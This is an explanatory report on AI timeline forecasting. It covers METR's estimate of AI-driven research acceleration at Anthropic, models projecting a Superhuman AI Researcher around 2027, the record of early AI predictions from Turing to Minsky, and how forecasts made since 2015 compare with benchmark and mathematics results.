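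The published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

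Outsiders can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, and the acceleration is a sign of self-improvement only if that attribution is right.

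The public evidence is ambiguous even about the speed-up. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR said the estimate may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Some of the acceleration may also have been a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging only by public models, progress could have continued at the old rate apart from a leap with Mythos, a new and more capable line of Anthropic models. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted well. This matters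 because a forecaster can extend a faster rate into the future but can't assume that a jump will happen again.

### Why a twofold speed-up may be larger than it sounds

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

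Capabilities improve through more training compute and better algorithms. AI research directly speeds up only the improvement in algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double (½ + ½ × 3 = 2). If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

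Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor. Raising that rate two- to threefold then takes four to nine times as much labor. Since researchers find the easiest improvements first, maintaining the faster rate also takes more labor over time. She therefore estimates that researchers now work as if they were about ten times as fast.

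Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match. The match is less impressive because self-reports are unreliable and her calculation leaves her many choices. If she had started from METR's estimate for all developers, 1.4, an even split between compute and algorithms would have required algorithms to improve only 1.8 times as fast, and the same square-root rule would have given an initial labor speed-up of about 3.

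### How the assessment became a forecast of 2027

Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. METR's numbers lead to about the same figure, since a rate of 1.9 is a gain of 0.9, and 80% of that gain is 0.72, for a rate of 1.72. In August, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

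They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
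| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that AI's improvement of its own software becomes self-sustaining | Some time in 2027 |
| Filter the AI Futures Model to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

For the filtered model, the group runs its simulation many times with different assumptions, discards every run in which AI's contribution in November 2026 doesn't match METR's estimate, and sees when the remaining runs reach the milestone. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 gives later dates, because it removes many of the runs with the fastest growth.

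Taking everything into account, the authors settled on 2027 as a whole rather than simply adopting February 2027. Their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 go as high as 65%, so at least one of them thinks it more likely than not that all white-collar work will become automatable within about a year.

Croxton reports that in the same month Sentinel moved its forecast from 2031 to about 2028. This should not count as independent confirmation if both groups were reacting to the same news about Anthropic.

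### Refitting a model after a surprise

The filter has a serious weakness because it depends on the 1.7-fold speed-up being accurate, and METR would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Applying the same 80% share to those figures gives an AI contribution between 1.24 and 2.6.

When an observation is very unlikely under a model, the measurement may be wrong. Suppose someone fully believed the August model, under which a speed-up this large had a 4% chance, and that METR would certainly report such a speed-up if it were real but had a 10% chance of reporting one if it were not. Out of 1,000 such cases, METR would report a large speed-up correctly in 40 and mistakenly in 96. That person should then put the chance that the reported speed-up is real at only 29%, or at 81% if METR's chance of a mistake were 1%. How far to change one's view depends on how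 much one trusts an assessment whose best evidence is hidden.

The model itself may also be wrong. Lifland and colleagues investigated why it had failed to predict the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion. Until they find the reason, it is hard to know whether the few runs that survive the filter got the right answer for the right reasons. The simple extrapolations help because some of them don't need the full model, and they still mostly give dates in 2027. But several rely on data from Anthropic, so they can't show whether the company's progress is typical.

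None of this justifies going back to the August dates. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate for all developers, with 80% of the gain attributed to AI, is 1.3 times, the top of that range, so even the less dramatic reading of the evidence suggests that AI is helping research at least as much as he expected.

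### Does faster progress on tests mean better researchers?

Much of the measured acceleration comes from work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that its evidence of acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted and where reinforcement learning works well. A Superhuman AI Researcher would also have to choose questions worth studying and recognise promising results, often long before anyone could tell whether the choice was right.

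The group's model and METR's tests are hard to reconcile. In the median run of the filtered model, AI had already reached the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Yet Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Designing evaluations is only one kind of research, and Anthropic's unreleased models may be better at it. Still, a median researcher in the field would presumably have produced something METR could use, which is a good reason to put the milestone later than the filtered model does.

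### Will the feedback keep growing?

Tom Davidson, whose compute-based model appeared in the previous section, thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but weaker evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labor, which increases total research effort, which produces better AI.

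The process accelerates if each pass through the chain produces a larger improvement than the last. If an improvement of one unit led to another of 0.8 units, then one of 0.64, and so on, the total would approach five units and the process would fade. If each improvement were instead 1.2 times as large as the one before, progress would keep accelerating until something else stopped it.

Davidson thinks the effect of better AI on research labor is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure how much that labor speeds up research as a whole, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A twofold speed-up without faster growth in computing power is evidence against economists who thought a shortage of it would prevent any large acceleration. The shortage could still matter at five or ten times the old pace, where he always thought it was more likely to. The value of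 some algorithms may also be visible only in much larger training runs, which extra labor can't provide.

He is unsure whether an explosion will happen, and less confident of one than the AI Futures Project. Even if the feedback fades, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. At three times the old pace, twenty years of work would take just under seven. A Superhuman AI Researcher could therefore arrive in 2027, while AGI, as LEAP defines it, might not arrive until the 2030s.

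## How did predictions made between 1950 and 2010 turn out?

Most AGI forecasts made since 2020 are for future years, so nobody can check them yet. Many older forecasts were for dates that have passed without AGI arriving. Prominent researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected machines to match people within a few decades at most, and they were wrong. Critics of AI often cite this record as a reason to doubt current forecasts. But most of the famous predictions came from a handful of people, and writers have misquoted several of them.

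### Turing's fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) introduced what is now called the Turing test. He predicted that in "about fifty years' time" computers would do well enough that the average interrogator would have at most a "70 per cent chance" of telling person from machine after five minutes. The machine would therefore fool at least 30% of interrogators by about 2000.

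In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance of passing for human with no questions barred, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. That means 2052 at the earliest, slightly later than the LEAP panel's median date for AGI. People often misread his prediction for 2000 as applying to unrestricted questioning too.

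The easier prediction came true about 23 years late. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that GPT-3.5 passed as human in 20% of online games and the best version of GPT-4 in 49.7%. IEEE Spectrum dismisses an earlier claim of success, for a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators talked to a person and a machine at the same time, as Turing described. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it over the real person as the human 73% of the time.

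Five minutes of conversation is a weak test of intelligence, though. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, passed as human in 22% of the 2023 games, only eight percentage points below Turing's threshold.

Turing's hardware estimate was much less accurate. He thought a billion binary digits of storage, about 125 megabytes, would be enough. LLaMa-3.1, which interrogators in the 2025 study picked as the human 56% of the time, has 405 billion weights. Even at one binary digit per weight, it would need about 400 times the storage he allowed.

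### Ten years for chess, twenty for everything

Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, set shorter deadlines. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were two of the founders of AI research, and Simon delivered the paper as a speech in November 1957. They predicted that within ten years:

- a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out;
- a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
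- a digital computer would write music that critics credited with real aesthetic value;
- most psychological theories would be computer programs, or qualitative statements about how such programs behave.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) cuts off the last of these predictions after "qualitative statements". In that form the prediction could hardly have failed, because psychology was already full of such statements. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording in a chapter on Simon.

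Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. By 2026, AI had also proved important new theorems. Psychology never took the form they expected. Nobody can really score the music prediction, because they didn't specify which critics have to agree. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that old forecasts are often too vague to judge, and that forecasters rarely gave probabilities.

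Some people had good reason to doubt Simon's chess prediction when he made it. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, one chess player who had read about the program behind it recalled laughing "because I knew too much about chess".

Simon's best-known prediction, made in 1960, was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", so the deadline was 1980. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) gives the 1960 date, but writers often cite the prediction from a book he published in 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early predictions in their original context for Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

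Muehlhauser probably reads Simon too generously. Comparative advantage explains why people might keep their jobs even if machines could do everything, because employers gain most by using machines where they outperform people by the widest margin. But Simon predicted that machines would "technologically" be able to do everything, and that forecast failed. His guess about which jobs would last longest has proved more accurate, as AI is still much further along in office work than in rough manual work.

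Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline passed in the 1990s.

Minsky may not have made a more extreme prediction attributed to him. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied it at the time and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser found several reasons to distrust the journalist, Brad Darrach, who called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot named Shakey could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

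Minsky recalled that in 1970 he agreed with John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", that building an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his 1970 view as more cautious than it was. Even so, the *Life* quotation is too doubtful to count against him.

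The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that a US Air Force study group thought it would be 1980 before machines alone could do "much thinking or problem solving of military significance". The group was giving the earliest date for something far narrower than AGI. The essay *My argument against AGI* misstates this as a 1960 Air Force prediction that machines matching human cognition would exist by 1980. Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners for about fifteen years before machines could do such work alone, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

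Four of these predictions are definite enough to compare the time allowed with the time taken:

| Prediction | Years allowed | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| A machine fools 30% of interrogators for five minutes (1950) | 50 | About 73 |
| A computer beats the world chess champion (1957) | 10 | 40 |
| A computer proves an important new theorem (1957) | 10 | 69 at most |
| Machines can do any work that a man can do (1960) | 20 | More than 66 |

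Turing allowed the most time, and his prediction was off by the smallest proportion. Chess took four times as long as Simon predicted, and machines still cannot do all human work after more than three times as long as he predicted.

### Was the early optimism typical?

Sarma and colleagues note that people commonly exaggerate the early hype, which came mainly from a few prominent researchers. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications do not mention when human-level AI might arrive. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

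The 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field, had more modest aims than its reputation suggests. In their proposal, the organisers promised only a significant advance on one or more problems over a summer. But in a talk on AI predictions, the researcher Stuart Armstrong described the participants as "basically predicting AGI or near-AGI" from a few months' work.

McCarthy, one of those organisers, does seem to have been an optimist. According to Moravec, McCarthy set up Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1977 he thought building one would take five to 500 years and require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins needed first.

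Others were skeptical from the start. At a 1961 discussion, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that computers would soon do much more. When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually be able to read, Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had attended the Dartmouth workshop, but he wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

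Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the earliest known poll in 1973. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", as worded in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Of these, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later.

Nearly three quarters therefore expected to wait at least 20 years, which is good evidence that Simon's and Minsky's timetables were not the general view by then. But the median answer was still too optimistic. It fell between 1992 and 2022, and would be about 2014 if the answers in that range were evenly spread. The poll was small and didn't ask how confident people were. Michie ran it in 1972, when much of the early enthusiasm had faded, so we can't tell from it what the same people would have said in 1960.

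Governments had also begun to lose patience. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no one had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Around 1973 the US defence research agency DARPA reduced its spending on AI, and Britain ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Many histories call this period the first AI winter, but they disagree about how severe it was. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson described the decade from 1975 as "boomtimes".

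The next boom came from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. By 1986, one was saving the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, then fell out of favour again. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* reports that its author, on finishing a PhD in 1990, was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

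Only the first of the two winters followed failed forecasts of AGI. The second followed the 1980s boom, which Muehlhauser concludes was mostly about useful commercial software. The database of predictions he examined contains only three forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extrapolated from computer hardware.

### Is AGI always twenty years away?

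*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of AI predictions, was based on that database. The study started with 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range.

The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive. They also found little support for the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

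The comparison between experts and others rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a date. The label "expert authority" marked predictions that relied on expert intuition without further argument, so Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field:

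| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, although each is small. The cluster is strongest among people who worked on AGI specifically, and only about a quarter of other AI researchers belonged to it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeated the original finding, despite its correction, that expert predictions are indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

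AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and entries that were not about general AI from its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* and added some missing predictions, which left 65. People who made predictions before 2000 expected human-level AI to be about as many years away as those who made them after 2000. Most of the predictions were made within two decades of one another, so the similarity is very weak evidence for the joke that AGI is always twenty years away.

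All six predictions made before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been (½)⁶, or about 1.6%. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered a prediction in public named dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, so famous quotations are a poor sample of what a field believes.

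The 65 predictions also represent fewer than 65 independent opinions. Muehlhauser traced 18 of them to a close-knit circle of futurists who met through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 to people whom a single interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Another five came from the earliest AI scientists.

### Did the skeptics do better?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most substantial early criticism of AI, a 1965 report for RAND called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that human intelligence depends on intuition and a feel for context that programmers can't spell out as rules. Muehlhauser expected to find the report weak, but concluded that it was largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. The systems that now handle language well learned to do so from examples rather than from written rules.

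Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", but elsewhere in his report he made clear that he meant a computer programmed with the symbolic techniques of the day. On that narrow reading he was mostly right, but he was wrong if the claim covers all digital computers, because neural networks run on them. He was wrong about chess even on the narrow reading. A program beat Dreyfus himself in 1967, and Deep Blue later beat the world champion by searching through enormous numbers of positions, so a task that requires intuition in people may not require it in a machine.

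Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised the rival method, neural networks, in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that such networks cannot solve certain kinds of problem. A standard example is a perceptron that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on:

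1. Either input alone must switch it on, so each weight must be greater than the threshold *t*.
2. It must stay off when both inputs are off and the total is zero, so *t* cannot be negative.
3. With both inputs on, the total is then greater than 2*t*, and so greater than *t*. The perceptron switches on when it should stay off.

Minsky and Papert's proofs about the networks of their day still hold, but their guess that adding more layers would not help much was wrong. A second layer is enough to solve this problem, and deep learning depends on extra layers. Funding for neural networks fell to almost nothing after the book. Minsky, who had expected AI to be largely solved within a generation, therefore helped hold back the method that has since come closest to that goal.

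Britain cut AI funding after a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. His main objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that considers ten options at each step has a hundred sequences to check after two steps and ten billion after ten, so success on a toy problem may not carry over to a real one. The objection was fair to the methods of the time, and AI researchers came to accept much of it. It applies to any program that checks every sequence, since a computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. Later programs got around the problem by learning which options were worth considering.

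Two other skeptics made claims about computers themselves. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in 1961 that translation requires intuition, which computers cannot have. Language models now translate well, so he was wrong at least about what translation requires. In the same year, Shannon suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, in which no single component has an easily described job. He was half right, because neural networks do spread their work across many components this way, but they are programs running on digital computers.

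The skeptics were generally right when they criticised a particular method and wrong when they extended the criticism to computers in general or to methods nobody had tried yet.

### Can old failures refute a new date?

Until AGI exists, every prediction that it would have arrived by now is wrong, however good the forecasters were. Predictions of later dates could still prove right, but nobody can score them yet. A list of predictions whose dates have passed will therefore show only failures, unless it also includes people who expected a long wait, such as the 42% in Michie's poll who said more than 50 years.

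All 15 expired predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data failed. From that record alone, a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession would give the next prediction a chance of (0 + 1) ÷ (15 + 2), or about 6%. But the rule treats the predictions as independent, when many of them shared the same assumptions. It also ignores everything else known about AI, so it would give a similarly low chance to a correct prediction made the year before AGI arrived. The record is a good reason to distrust confidence without evidence, but it can't show that a particular date is wrong.

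Simon and Newell's predictions failed partly because they had very little evidence. They conceded in the 1957 speech that examples of successful programs were "still very few". Many of their colleagues also believed, wrongly, that a machine that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Forecasters now have much better evidence from years of measured trends, but the steepest trends are in programming and mathematics. Anyone who extends them to every office job could be repeating the mistake about chess.

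Armstrong and Sotala argue that people can predict progress fairly well when it takes only steady work and money, but not when it needs a new idea. The advances Simon and Minsky predicted turned out to need several new ideas as well as vastly faster computers. The dates that forecasters now extrapolate from trends are reliable only if AGI needs no idea that the trends leave out.

At least one older extrapolation has held up well. *2006* (2007), an essay on the history and future of AI, predicted that within 25 years hardware and software together would produce fairly general problem-solvers that were better than most people in many commercially valuable fields. Five years before that deadline, this is already largely true of programming. Since 2015, forecasters have often expected AI to take longer than it did, which is the opposite of Simon's mistake.

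## How have forecasts made since 2015 turned out?

Forecasts made since 2015 have missed in both directions. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, and in mathematics they were wrong by decades. But many of the best-known predictions about jobs and driverless cars set dates that passed before the technology was ready. Nobody can score the predicted AGI dates yet, so the record covers only nearer events.

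### What researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers to date 32 specific tasks as well as HLMI. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median dates from that survey and the 2022 one with what had happened by 2023. These are some of them:

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Happened |
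|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

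The 2016 group did well. By Alexander's count they were too early on six milestones and too late on six, and only Angry Birds fell outside the range they were 90% sure of. Levermore (2023) similarly estimated that the group had expected about nine of the 32 milestones by February 2023, and judged that ten had happened.

Levermore also calculated the researchers' Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and the researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times sooner. But 0.21 is not impressive, since answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The researchers judged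 the overall pace well, but there is less evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. Text and programming moved faster than they expected, while games and robotics moved more slowly.

The researchers surveyed in 2022 did much worse. All nine milestones that Alexander counted as met came before the median date they had forecast, and eight came so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. Some had already happened when the survey was taken. For example, the median respondent expected AI to write simple Python in 2025, but Alexander thinks it first did so in 2021.

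Respondents can be partly excused for their forecast on the Python question. The system had to work from a description of a sorted list and a few examples of lists being sorted, so a careful respondent could doubt that any existing system qualified. That excuse doesn't apply to five milestones that ChatGPT met when it came out three months after the survey closed. Respondents had placed those milestones four to ten years away.

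Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than a date. Between 2016 and 2022, the median dates would have stayed the same if people had kept to their dates, and moved six years later if they had kept to the same number of years. The typical date moved three years later. The 2016 group may therefore have been partly lucky, because AI happened to reach the medium-hard tasks after about the number of years people usually name.

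These grades also depend heavily on judgement. Alexander counts two milestones, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from a new angle, as met when scoring the 2016 survey but unmet when scoring the 2022 one.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers had already moved their forecast for when AI would routinely prove publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. But when AI Impacts asked in December 2024 when AI would solve a famous open problem, the median answer was about 2054. In the 2023 version of that question, which Grace and colleagues print in full, the AI is given a list of long-unsolved problems and must solve one "without more input from humans".

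The wait was 21 months. If the chance had been the same every year, a median of 2054 would have implied only about a 4% chance of a solution that soon. LEAP's experts were closer in 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would either solve a Millennium Prize problem or meet the easier condition of substantially helping to solve one.

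The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point where the equations give infinite speeds, within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, gives a proof that it can. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

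Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) noted that the result was controversial from the first day. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute matters for scoring the forecast because the question ruled out human help.

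OpenAI's next release fits the question's condition better. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI published results on more than 370 other problems, most of them from a single prompt. Few of these problems are as famous as Navier–Stokes. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on fewer than one in ten.

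On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern the pattern of the prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the most famous problem in mathematics. On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

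Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after four checks:

1. The formal statement in Lean's mathematics library really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
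3. The code proves that exact statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid, according to Lean's own checker and several others that different people wrote in different programming languages.

These checks show that the hypothesis is true but not why, and mathematicians may need years to extract the ideas from the proof. Torres also notes that Alpöge guided Claude for months. The Riemann proof is a greater achievement than the October results, but because of that guidance it doesn't meet the survey's condition that AI work alone.

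### How close were the benchmark forecasts?

LEAP's panelists also forecast AI scores on specific tests, and AI exceeded most of the forecasts within months. The table combines figures from Todd, a panel member, with those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and its later report on AGI dates.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
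|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026; most panelists went lower | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard set (programming problems) | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025; Todd gives 53% by the end of that month |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Experts: 3.4 hours by end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
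| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The programming result is noisy. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five, while earlier models had together solved three. Still, the experts had not expected that score for another five years. The institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

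Another group did much better over a single year. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, asked its readers to forecast 2025. The 421 people who answered were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI reports the main results:

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
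| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect largely because of when the survey ran. OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%, while the survey was open, so people who answered afterwards had much better information. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that this score already beat the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before they knew about o3.

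Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date figure for OpenAI. The three companies' revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and it grew nearly fivefold. Many respondents expected it to double or triple, so even with the right starting point they would have forecast at most about $19 billion.

Revenue also surprised people who expected very fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed more slowly overall than in their "AI 2027" scenario. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's figure for that month at around $65 billion a year.

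### Whose forecasts were best?

In Todd's October 2026 comparison, company leaders and experts did better than superforecasters and the public. This ranking may change. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

Todd also scored his own forecasts. In March 2025 he wrote an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. By his count, about three of its informal predictions were on track and three or four were too slow. On LEAP, three of his five forecasts fell within the range he had given, and the other two were much too low. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for 2026 may turn out too high.

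Todd has argued publicly that AI moves faster than people think, so he has an interest in that conclusion, and he chose which forecasts to compare. But he reports his own errors in detail, and the institute's figures support his main finding about experts and superforecasters.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Company leaders look worse on a different list. AI Forecast Ledger has settled five prominent predictions and marks only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, as correct. Besides Musk's prediction about AI smarter than any human, the misses are:

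- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years.
- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

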